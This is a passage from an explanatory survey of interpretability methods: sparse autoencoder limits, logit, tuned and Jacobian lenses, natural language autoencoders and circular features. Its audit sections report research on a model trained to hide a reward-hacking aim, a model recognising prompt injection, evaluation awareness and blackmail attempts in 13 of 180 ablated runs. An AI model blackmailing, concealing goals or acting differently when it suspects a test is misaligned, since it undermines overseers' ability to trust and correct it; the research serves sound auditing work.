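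The dictionary was also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. Concepts that occurred more often in the training text were more likely to have their own feature. The researchers estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion working features to include a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens. Existing features can sometimes represent a concept in combination when it has no feature of its own. For example, a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for New York State together identify New York City.

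Templeton and colleagues thought the model probably had orders of magnitude more features than they had found. Finding the rest, in every layer, would take far more compute than training the model did, and they called this untenable without more efficient algorithms.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a top-k SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. Only 7% of its features were inactive, so it had about 15 million working features, compared with roughly 12 million in Anthropic's largest SAE. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes an SAE for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters. The activations from a single layer for 3 billion tokens took up 33 terabytes. In February 2026, Chris Olah of Anthropic said his team had trained the largest SAEs to date on thousands of chips, according to Blockchain.News' *Largest Sparse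 Autoencoders Trained on Thousands of Chips* (2026). The article doesn't give the SAEs' size.

### What the reconstruction loses

To measure how much the reconstruction error matters, researchers replace x with x̂ while the model runs and see how much worse its predictions become. With the 16-million-feature SAE in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. The same SAE gets a nearly perfect 98.2% on another common measure, which compares the harm to predictions with the harm from setting the whole residual stream to zero. Setting the stream to zero ruins the predictions so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

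Larger SAEs help, but slowly. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the error as a share of the variance:

error = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

C is the compute used for the SAE as a fraction of the compute used to train GPT-4. Halving the part that depends on C would take nearly 4,000 times as much compute, and the 0.09 would remain. Gao and colleagues suggest that this remainder may be noise, or structure that a sparse sum of directions cannot capture.

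The share of variance explained is also an imperfect guide to how much an SAE's errors harm the model's predictions. He and colleagues found that raising the number of active features from 80 to 160 in SAEs for Qwen3-1.7B hardly changed the share of variance explained but generally improved the model's predictions. Evidently, a small error can lie along directions that later layers rely on.

### Splitting and absorption

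The San Francisco features in the table illustrate splitting, where a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several more specific ones that have similar directions. Larger dictionaries also contain new features, such as a group for earthquakes that had no counterpart in the smallest SAE. The method does not determine whether San Francisco is one concept or eleven. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an unlimited dictionary with k = 1 could reconstruct every possible activation perfectly by having a separate feature for each, but would explain nothing.

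Absorption, a term from David Chanin and colleagues, is harder to notice. It happens when a general feature is inactive on some inputs it applies to because a more specific feature also represents the general concept there. For example, let (1, 0) be the direction for words beginning with "w" and (0, 1) the direction for whales, and let the activation on "whale" be (1, 1). An SAE with these two features gives each a strength of 1, so the penalty is 2λ. If the whale feature instead points along (0.71, 0.71), it alone can reconstruct the activation with a strength of 1.41, and the penalty drops to 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are exact, so training favours the second. The "w" feature is then active on "water" and "window" but not on "whale".

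Someone who labelled that feature from its strongest examples would see a clean pattern and miss the exception. Similarly, a fraud feature in a monitoring tool could stay inactive on a common type of fraud that had its own feature. Training a top-k SAE also favours absorption, because absorption frees one of the k places. Matryoshka SAEs reduce the problem by training nested dictionaries, in which the general features must also work without the specific ones. Smith and colleagues considered them a substantial improvement.

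### Random seeds and random baselines

If an SAE recovered the model's own concepts, training it twice should give the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learn different features. *Aligned Training* (2026) proposes a way to make the features more stable. Yao and colleagues point out that even a perfectly repeatable result would depend on the choice of coordinates. If we stretch the space, an SAE with the same feature strengths still exists, but its squared errors change, so training may produce a different dictionary.

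In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested directly whether SAEs recover known directions, using activations built from 3,200 such directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all the features were equally common, a top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, a variant that picks the largest strengths across a whole batch of activations, recovered only 3 of the 3,200, yet it explained about 67% of the variance, which would normally count as respectable. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, the top-k SAE recovered 43% and the three other designs recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them the most common features. All four explained about 71% of the variance.

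In a real model the true features are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with deliberately handicapped ones. Some had random decoder directions that training could not change, some had random encoders, and some had directions that could move only while their cosine with the random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. On Gemma 2 2B, the handicapped SAEs came close to the ordinary ones:

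| Measure | Handicapped SAE | Ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Score of the labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These SAEs could still learn a good deal under the 0.8 limit. A vector that meets it can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its starting point, whereas two random vectors at this width typically have a cosine of about 0.02. But the comparison shows that an SAE can score well on all four measures even if training has only adjusted its initial directions. If each direction ends up near its random start, that may also help explain why different seeds give different dictionaries.

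Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomized the language model instead. In many settings, SAEs trained on Pythia models with random parameters had label and reconstruction scores similar to those of SAEs from trained models. This can happen because a random network still passes on which token it received, and a feature for one particular word is easy to describe. The result is much harder to extend to the bridge feature, because there is no reason to expect a network with random parameters to use the same direction for a sentence in Japanese and a photograph.

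### Google DeepMind's negative results

Scaling SAEs to larger models had been one of two main goals of the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues reported that the team was giving this research a lower priority. They had reasoned that a good SAE should already make possible something that simpler methods could not do, and had chosen the task of detecting harmful intent in users' requests, which seemed to suit SAEs.

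They trained probes for Gemma 2 9B on about 4,000 prompts, some of them harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks (text meant to get around a model's refusals). They tested the probes on different datasets with new jailbreaks and with harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as an instruction to list synonyms for the key words in a dangerous request. They expected a few well-chosen SAE features to carry over to the new prompts better than an ordinary linear probe, which can draw on any accidental pattern in the activations.

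Instead, the linear probe generalized better than the SAE features, with an AUROC of 1.0 on prompts like those it was trained on and 0.999 on the new ones. No single SAE feature could fit the training prompts. Probes that used about 20 features fitted them and worked on similar prompts, but did clearly worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap between single features and the linear probe.

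Another test suggests that reconstruction error is one cause. When Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on x̂ instead of x, AUROC fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on new ones, so the SAE had discarded information that the probes needed to generalize. But results from one task can't separate this explanation from another: harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect SAE would have failed.

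Other results also contributed to the team's change of course. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with simple alternatives on many datasets. SAE probes sometimes won on individual datasets, but adding them to a combination of the alternatives did not consistently improve results. Other groups had reported that SAEs performed poorly at removing knowledge from models and, in AxBench, at steering them. In December 2025, the team set out its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which recommends starting with methods such as prompting and probing and adding complexity only when they fail.

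### Detecting known concepts and discovering unknown ones

Defenders of SAEs reply that these tests measure the wrong thing. A probe trained on thousands of labelled examples of a known concept should do better, but an SAE may be more useful when nobody knows what to look for. In one example from Templeton and colleagues, Claude 3 Sonnet falsely wrote to a user that it had forgotten a word. A feature for inner conflict, which they would not have thought to test for, was active. When they strengthened it, the model wrote that it could not forget. They also computed directions from differences in activations, using the same few examples they had used to pick out features. They could not interpret any of these directions, and most failed to steer the model.

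Smith and colleagues found that one of the SAE features that best separated their harmful prompts from the harmless ones seemed to stand for question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so any probe could have learned to detect them. They corrected the data before running the comparison, so the SAE had helped the linear probe perform best.

Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods could expose such flaws too, such as reading the ordinary texts that a linear probe scores highest. This weakens the case for using SAEs to check a dataset. It matters less for the example of the forgotten word, where there was no labelled dataset and so no probe to inspect. An SAE used for this purpose also doesn't need a complete or unique dictionary, as long as researchers treat each feature as a hypothesis and test it by another method.

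### Uses and modifications in 2026

Anthropic uses SAEs largely for discovery. In *Circuits Updates* (June 2026), Der, Kamath and Thompson describe how researchers look for the features that were active in transcripts where a model behaves worryingly. Some of these features represent distress or awareness of being tested. The researchers can then use these features as probes on other transcripts, or in graphs that trace how the model reached its answer. But even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them related to syntax or particular words.

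Der, Kamath and Thompson averaged the residual stream over each whole turn of a conversation and trained an SAE on the averages. In one test, a model wrongly said that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it was 95. The strongest features of an ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature of the turn-averaged SAE was about wrong answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the turn-averaged features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it had to match a description to one of ten turns, it chose correctly for 74% of the turn-averaged descriptions and 95% of the ordinary ones, which often contain exact phrases.

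*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) pursues a similar idea with SAEs that encode passages instead of single tokens. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) applies one dictionary to many stages of a model's training, to follow how the rows of the unembedding develop. Sharing a dictionary lets researchers track one feature over time, which would be hard with separately trained SAEs whose features don't match. The shared dictionary explained 81–92% of the variance in four models. On the smallest model, it came within 10 percentage points of separate SAEs at every stage, with far fewer active features.

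Researchers outside the large companies mostly use published SAEs, many of which can be browsed on Neuronpedia, a public website. He et al. released SAEs for three Qwen3 models and used selected features to make the models refuse requests. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) uses SAEs for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models to study how the language of a model's answer is determined. Each of these SAEs has tens or hundreds of thousands of features, but at most hundreds are active for any one activation, few enough to check individually.

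## Translating a residual-stream vector into words

Each feature of a sparse autoencoder needs a label before anyone can interpret it. Several other methods take a residual-stream vector from the middle of a model and directly return words, either as a ranked list of tokens or as a written description.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The simplest method, the logit lens, treats an intermediate vector h_ℓ as if it were the final one:

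softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

Here ℓ is the layer, W_U is the unembedding and norm is the model's final normalization. Merullo and colleagues used this method and found that "Poland" ranked first in some layers and "Warsaw" ranked first in later ones.

The logit lens assumes that a direction means the same thing in layer ℓ as in the last layer. This is roughly true in late layers, because whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, but it is less true in early layers. Suppose, for example, that d = 2 and a middle layer represents spiders along (1, 0), while the unembedding row for "spider" is (0, 1). The later layers cancel the first coordinate and add its value to the second, so (1, 0) becomes (0, 1). The model then gives "spider" a final score of 1, but the logit lens gives it 0 when applied to the middle layer's (1, 0).

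The tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer, consisting of a matrix A_ℓ and a vector b_ℓ:

softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

Training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ until these probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible. The tuned lens therefore predicts the output well from an early layer, but the early vector may not represent that output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, compares the two lenses on a question about the colour of an unnamed planet. The logit lens gave meaningless fragments below layer 58, then "Mars" and "red". (Layer numbers are percentages of the model's depth.) The tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onwards, skipping "Mars". In the earliest layers, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage came from b_ℓ, which is the same for every input.

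### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues proposed a different correction, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, which starts from cause and effect. If we add a very small vector δ to the stream at layer ℓ and position t, the final vector at the same or a later position t′ changes by approximately

(∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) δ

The term in brackets is a Jacobian, a d × d matrix of derivatives, and it differs from text to text. The J-lens uses the average:

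J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all t, all t′ ≥ t, and 1,000 prompts

Each prompt is 128 tokens of text similar to the model's training data. The lens then replaces all the later layers with this one matrix:

softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ leaves every vector unchanged, this is the logit lens. In the spider example, the later layers turn (x, y) into (0, x + y), so J_ℓ has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). Multiplying the unembedding row (0, 1) by J_ℓ gives (1, 1), whose dot product with (1, 0) is 1, the correct score.

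Row i of W_U J_ℓ is the J-lens direction for token i at layer ℓ. Apart from normalization, the token's score is the dot product of this row with h_ℓ. The row is a probe under Yao and colleagues' distinction between probes and displacements, but Gurnee and colleagues also add it to activations as if it were a displacement. The derivation doesn't guarantee that adding the row will have the intended effect, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

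Averaging the Jacobian over many prompts separates a direction's general effect on the model's output from its effect in one text. Suppose a small push along the direction for spiders raises the score of "spider" by 1 on each of ten prompts. On only one of them, which asks about legs, it also raises "eight" by 2. The Jacobian for that prompt alone would rank "eight" first, but the average increase over all ten is 1 for "spider" and 0.2 for "eight". Hernandez and colleagues also averaged Jacobians for relations such as country–capital, using a handful of examples of one relation instead of general text.

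The J-lens counts effects on later words as well as the next one. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains why this helps in one of the invited responses Anthropic published with the paper (*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). After reading "Michael Jordan", a model already represents basketball, although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. Counting effects on later words helps the J-lens find that representation. In the paper's quantitative tests, J-lenses limited to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens.

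Nanda also suggests why derivatives work better than the regression behind the tuned lens. The regression picks up whatever tends to accompany a concept, including results that later layers have not yet computed, whereas a derivative measures only the effect of a change too small to set off that later computation.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six kinds of prompt that involve a known intermediate concept found in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens ranked these concepts higher than the other lenses did on all six, though only slightly higher than the logit lens on two of them. On multi-step questions, ablating the concept's J-lens direction changed the output about twice as much as ablating the corresponding logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, which is the usual test of a lens, but this is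 an acceptable weakness if the aim is to find intermediate steps.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens gives mostly unreadable results in the first third of the model. From about layer 38 to layer 92, its top tokens tend to name abstract concepts that persist over several positions. In the last few layers, the top tokens switch to the next word of the output.

### The J-space

A vocabulary has many more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so the J-lens directions together can span the whole stream. Any vector is then some combination of them, and calling a vector "verbalizable" on that basis would be empty. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few directions at a time, with no negative weights:

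x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + … + x_k v_k, with every xᵢ ≥ 0

Each vᵢ is the J-lens direction of some token, and k is usually at most 25. The J-space is the set of all vectors of this form. The J-space component of an activation is the closest such vector, and the remainder is counted as outside the J-space. For example, let three tokens have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and let k = 1. The J-space vector closest to (3, 1) is (3, 0), so the remainder is (0, 1).

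Approximating an activation with J-lens directions resembles the way a sparse autoencoder reconstructs one, but the J-lens dictionary comes from the vocabulary and the model's derivatives, and it is not meant to account for the whole activation. In the middle layers, about 25 J-lens directions typically improved the reconstruction more than random directions did. Together they explained less than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explained.

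The lens's top 25 words represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read ranked in the top 25 at any comma across all the middle layers combined, and only one or two did in any single layer. When the list was 80 words from one category, such as animals, nearly all of them ranked that high once the model had read the first few, including words it had not read yet, so the lens was evidently showing the category through the names of its members.

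### Swapping one concept for another

Gurnee and colleagues exchange two concepts in an activation using the concepts' J-lens directions, v₁ and v₂. They write the part of the activation that lies in the plane of v₁ and v₂ as c₁v₁ + c₂v₂, then swap c₁ with c₂. The part perpendicular to the plane stays the same. In one test, they asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the J-lens just before the answer, and the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped "Soccer" with "Rugby" at every position, it answered "Rugby".

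This result alone isn't surprising, since they had chosen the directions for their effect on output. A harder test started from concept vectors that they had found without the lens. They recorded the activation just before the model's answer to "Tell me about" a concept and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into its J-space component, which held only 6–7% of the variance, and the remaining 93% or so. In a similar test on two-step questions, the J-space component held roughly 10–15% of the variance. The table shows how often swaps along each part succeeded:

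| Direction of the swap | Naming test: new item in the top five | Two-step questions: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In the last row, the researchers kept the relevant J-space coordinates at their normal values throughout the run. The remainder then had almost no effect, so most of the effect it had before came from later layers rebuilding the concept in the J-space.

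In the naming test, the researchers scaled all the changes to the same size, which made the J-space component nearly four times as large, relative to the remainder, as in the original vector. The 59% and 5% therefore compare effects per unit of length, and don't show that the small component has a larger effect than the large one at their original sizes.

To answer the two-step questions, the model must first work out a concept that the question doesn't state. One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-lens ranked "spider" highly in middle layers, and swapping "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swapping in a random concept from the same category produced the answer matching that concept in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

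Concepts also appear in an order consistent with a chain of steps. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the J-lens in Opus 4.5 gave the top rank to 21 around layer 71, to 42 about eight layers later, and to 49 only in the final layers. In a rhyming couplet, replacing the planned rhyme "fight" with "light" also changed the preceding word from "coming" to "morning".

A direction that many parts of the model can use should work for any question about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues made the same swap, such as from France to China, in prompts about capitals, languages and continents. Across countries, months, animals and number words, the swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words, whose directions were only weakly present before the swap. Either the model calculates with small numbers in some other way,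 or its directions for them don't match those of the number tokens.

Nanda raised an alternative explanation for the results on factual questions. If the vectors for "France" and "Paris" both contain a general French component, swapping "France" might change the answer directly, with no second step. In that case, swapping the answer itself should work at least as well in the same layers. In the Claude models, swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17 percent. This is evidence against Nanda's alternative.

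But when Nanda and two colleagues repeated the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda thinks their questions may have been too easy and included too many pairs like France and Paris. They reproduced the results on multilingual prompts and misspelled words, and got a weaker result on the test of naming an item. They could not reproduce the poetry and arithmetic results, possibly because they made errors or because Qwen is a weaker model. Nanda still found the overall case for a store of intermediate concepts compelling, but was not convinced of every detail about its properties.

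### Tasks that depend on the J-space

A model can use the same information with or without the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while the model read the question. When asked to name the language, it answered "French". When asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. The J-lens ranked "Spanish" highly in both kinds of task, so a concept's high ranking doesn't show that the model is using its J-space representation for the current task.

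In another experiment, the model had to continue a text with lines of even width. This requires tracking the number of characters in a line, yet no numbers appeared in the J-lens. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers did appear, and replacing those in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same replacement did not affect where the model broke its lines.

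To remove the J-space more generally, they ablated the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position in a range of layers. They spared any token that ranked among the model's ten most likely next words, so that the ablation wouldn't simply block the answer. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell from near perfect to near zero. On 14 kinds of task, the effects differed sharply:

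| Little or no effect | Large drop |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Multi-step questions |
| Finding answers in a given text | Summaries and translation |
| Judging sentiment | Completing analogies |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Writing sonnets |

The ablated Sonnet 4.5 did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, on the tasks in the right-hand column. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working. The model can use written steps in place of the intermediate concepts, because it reads the steps back from the text.

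Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to a global workspace. In the neuroscience theory of that name, information becomes consciously accessible when the brain makes it available to many specialized processes at once. They call the resemblance partly functional, and note that a transformer has no recurrent loops within a single pass. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, welcomed the parallels but pointed to several differences, including that the model has no body or lasting episodic memory. Whether a model has experiences is a separate question, and Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the results don't answer it for Claude.

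### Reading a model during an audit

The J-lens can reveal concepts that an auditor wouldn't have thought to look for. In one test of Claude Opus 4.5, an auditing agent returned fabricated search results about Anthropic, and the model ignored them without comment. While the model read the results, the top J-lens tokens included "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model had classified them as a prompt injection (text planted to manipulate a model). Nanda wrote that this explanation would not have occurred to him.

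Gurnee and colleagues also examined a model that other researchers had trained to give the kinds of answers reward models are biased toward, and to hide this aim. Reward models are the systems that score answers during training. "Reward" and "bias" ranked among the top 25 J-lens tokens even on ordinary questions such as a multiplication problem. They never ranked that high in a comparison model, and the logit lens showed neither word. Nanda was impressed, but warned that such narrow training can make a model constantly represent the topic of that training, so a hidden aim in a real model might be harder to see.

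An experiment on the blackmail scenario from the emotion study is harder to interpret. In 71% of runs without ablation, Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test, and it attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers ablated the J-lens directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", the model mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. The researchers conclude that recognizing the test had helped prevent blackmail. Nanda objects that the ablation may mainly stop the model from writing those words. The model reads its own reasoning, so leaving them out could change its behaviour regardless of what it had represented beforehand.

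Gurnee and colleagues don't consider the J-lens sufficient for monitoring. A harmful behaviour that had become routine might bypass the J-space, as line breaking does. Nanda expects many false positives and would use the lens to suggest explanations, which other methods then have to confirm.

### Single tokens and noisy early layers

Because the J-lens has one direction per token, it represents "blackmail" only as the fragment "black". It also returns an unordered list, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to a statement about a spider's legs or to three unrelated topics. Some lists make no sense to people, and Gurnee and colleagues have not determined how often that happens.

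The concepts the lens can find also depend on the model's vocabulary. Qwen's includes single Chinese tokens that stand for whole phrases. Nanda's group noticed that tokens meaning "what does it mean" ranked highly on puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text. Steering against these tokens made the model less likely to recognize a pun. An English vocabulary has no single token for this phrase, so the J-lens could miss the same concept in a model without such tokens.

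For longer words, Gurnee and colleagues tried a method they call the template lens. Claude writes short passages that naturally lead up to a word without containing it. The researchers average the activations at the end of these passages, subtract the average for all words, and multiply by the inverse of the covariance matrix:

t = Σ⁻¹ (average before this word − average before all words)

This is the most accurate linear classifier from the example with two correlated coordinates, apart from a small term that keeps the inverse stable. It is related to the J-lens by Stein's lemma, a theorem about normally distributed variables. If activations x have a normal distribution and g(x) is the probability of the word, then

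average of ∇g(x) = Σ⁻¹ × average of g(x)(x − mean of x)

The left side is an average derivative, as in the J-lens, and the right side is essentially the template. Real activations are not normally distributed, so the match is approximate. Still, swapping the templates for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Swapping the first fragments of their names did not. Like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes gives the final answer and skips the intermediate steps.

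The J-lens output for early layers may be noisy because the vectors there contain nothing that corresponds to words, or because the J-lens fails to read what they contain. *R-lens* offers evidence for the second explanation. The R-lens computes the average in the same way but changes some of the derivatives, because errors build up as derivatives pass back through many layers. For instance, gated neurons multiply two numbers that both depend on the stream. For the product x × x at x = 3, the slope times x is 18, twice the output of 9. The R-lens halves each factor's contribution, which brings the total back to 9. It also treats the divisor in normalization as a constant.

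On the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens found "Japan" at layer 2 and the J-lens found it at layer 14 (these are actual layer numbers). The R-lens's advantage grew with model size and was absent in the smallest models. In nearly all the models, ablating the R-lens directions for intermediate concepts also lowered accuracy more than ablating the J-lens directions. At least some early vectors therefore contain word-like concepts that the J-lens misses.

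In October 2026, Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey described another version, the J++ lens, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. The original J-lens gives every position equal weight in its average, although the derivatives at some positions are very noisy. The J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians into one matrix per layer using learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor results. The J++ lens also uses the R-lens's changes to the derivatives and filters out tokens that keep appearing for no good reason. In tests that the developers describe as preliminary, it found intermediate concepts more reliably than either the J-lens or the R-lens.

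The J-lens does not always do better than the logit lens. *J-Lens*, a LessWrong post about a failed replication, reports that in GPT-2 small the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested. Using 150 text sequences instead of 30 made no difference. This is partly expected, because the J-lens is poor at predicting the next token in Claude too, but the post reports that it also did worse on a task where it should have had the advantage. GPT-2 small is older and much smaller than Claude or Qwen 3.6 27B, and it may do too little multi-step processing for the J-lens to detect much.

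### Natural language autoencoders

A list of tokens cannot express how concepts relate to each other, but a sentence can. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained language models to write such descriptions. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models that both start as copies of the model under study:

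1. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of one token's embedding and writes a description z.
2. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that h came from, reads z and produces a vector ĥ.

Training minimizes the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns by regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation and receives a higher reward for those that lead to smaller reconstruction errors, so nobody has to supply the correct description.

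The objective doesn't require z to be readable, or even to be about the text, so two copies of a model could in principle end up using a code that people can't read. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the preceding text, and later penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point. After training on the summaries alone, the reconstructor accounted for 30–40% of the variance in the activations. Further training raised this to 60–80%, and the descriptions became more informative, for example about a user's occupation.

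The researchers tested one description by editing it. Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", usually with the rhyme "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the end of that first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the residual stream. At a high enough strength, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This worked only about half the time, and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

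NLAs also helped Anthropic find a fault in its training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions referred to the other language well before the model began writing in it, and suggested that the model had taken the user for a non-native English speaker. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. These examples confirmed the explanation independently of the NLA.

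Anthropic also used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, to look for cases where the model represented a situation as a test without saying so. According to Noqta (2026), a technology site, the descriptions indicated this in about 16% of tasks involving destructive code and 26% of prompts from a coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had no record of what the model really represented, so they checked whether the rate changed as expected, and it fell when they made the test prompts more realistic. This supports comparing rates between sets of prompts more than it supports relying on the rate for any one set.

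In another test, AI agents investigated a model with an implanted hidden motive. Noqta reports that agents with an NLA identified the motive in 12–15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools.

The main danger is that a fluent description can be wrong. Given a text about a historical dynasty, an NLA may name a particular king whom the text never mentions. The training objective does little to prevent such errors. If the reconstructor produces nearly the same vector for two kings of one dynasty, naming the wrong one barely worsens the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions usually get the theme right even when the details are false, and that claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so they read descriptions for recurring themes.

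Auditors most want to verify claims such as that the model suspects a test, but they can't check these by reading the text, as they can with claims about the text itself. Even an absurd description is hard to refute. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an outside study, avoids calling a description false when it mentions dogs and the text is a baking recipe, because the model might represent dogs for some reason.

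The J-lens is less prone to fabrication, since it is computed from the model's own derivatives and can only rank tokens. In a test with auditing agents, it did about as well as NLAs in some cases, but much worse on language switching and reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in its scoring. Nanda suggests that single tokens may describe reward hacking poorly, since "reward" could mean many things. The comparison is uncertain because the answers it treated as correct may have been wrong.

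## Concepts that no single fixed direction captures

Probes, steering vectors and the Jacobian lens give each concept one direction. This works badly for concepts whose values form a curve, whose direction changes with the context, or whose meaning depends on how they combine with other concepts.

### Days of the week on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues looked for concepts that need more than one dimension. They grouped sparse autoencoder features with similar directions, rebuilt activations from one group at a time, and examined their shapes. In GPT-2 small, the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

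An idealized version shows what a circle makes possible. Number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, and place day k at an angle of 2πk/7, which is about 51.4° times k:

day k = (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

Adding n days then means rotating by n × 51.4°. Saturday is day 5, at 257.1°, with coordinates (−0.22, −0.97). Adding three days rotates it by 154.3° to 411.4°, which is the same angle as 51.4° because a full turn is 360°. That is the angle of Tuesday, at (0.62, 0.78), so the same rule works across the end of the week.

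A single axis cannot do this. On a line, the corresponding step from each day to the next is

x → ax + b

Suppose each day of the week is a number x on a line, and moving to the next day maps x to ax + b. Seven steps must return every day to where it started, which requires a⁷ = 1, so a must be 1. Seven steps then add 7b, so b must be 0, and the map leaves every day in place. If the days are instead spaced evenly around a unit circle, with Monday at (1, 0), a constant offset still doesn't work, because the step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78) and the step from Thursday to Friday is (0, −0.87).

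Each individual day can still have a direction. The dot product with Monday's vector is 1 for Monday and at most 0.62 for any other day, so a probe with a threshold of 0.8 detects Monday perfectly. But no single direction captures the day of the week as a quantity that one can count forward.

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions about days correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. Of 144 questions about months, Mistral answered 125 correctly and Llama 143. The researchers then moved the activation for the starting day or month to another point on the circle and set the rest of that activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 questions about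 days correctly, so having a circle doesn't mean that a model can calculate with it.

Circles can also arise for reasons unrelated to calculation. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observe that how often two months occur together in text depends only on the interval between them. They prove that this symmetry produces a circle in word embeddings. Their result extends the earlier explanation of word offsets by co-occurrence counts.

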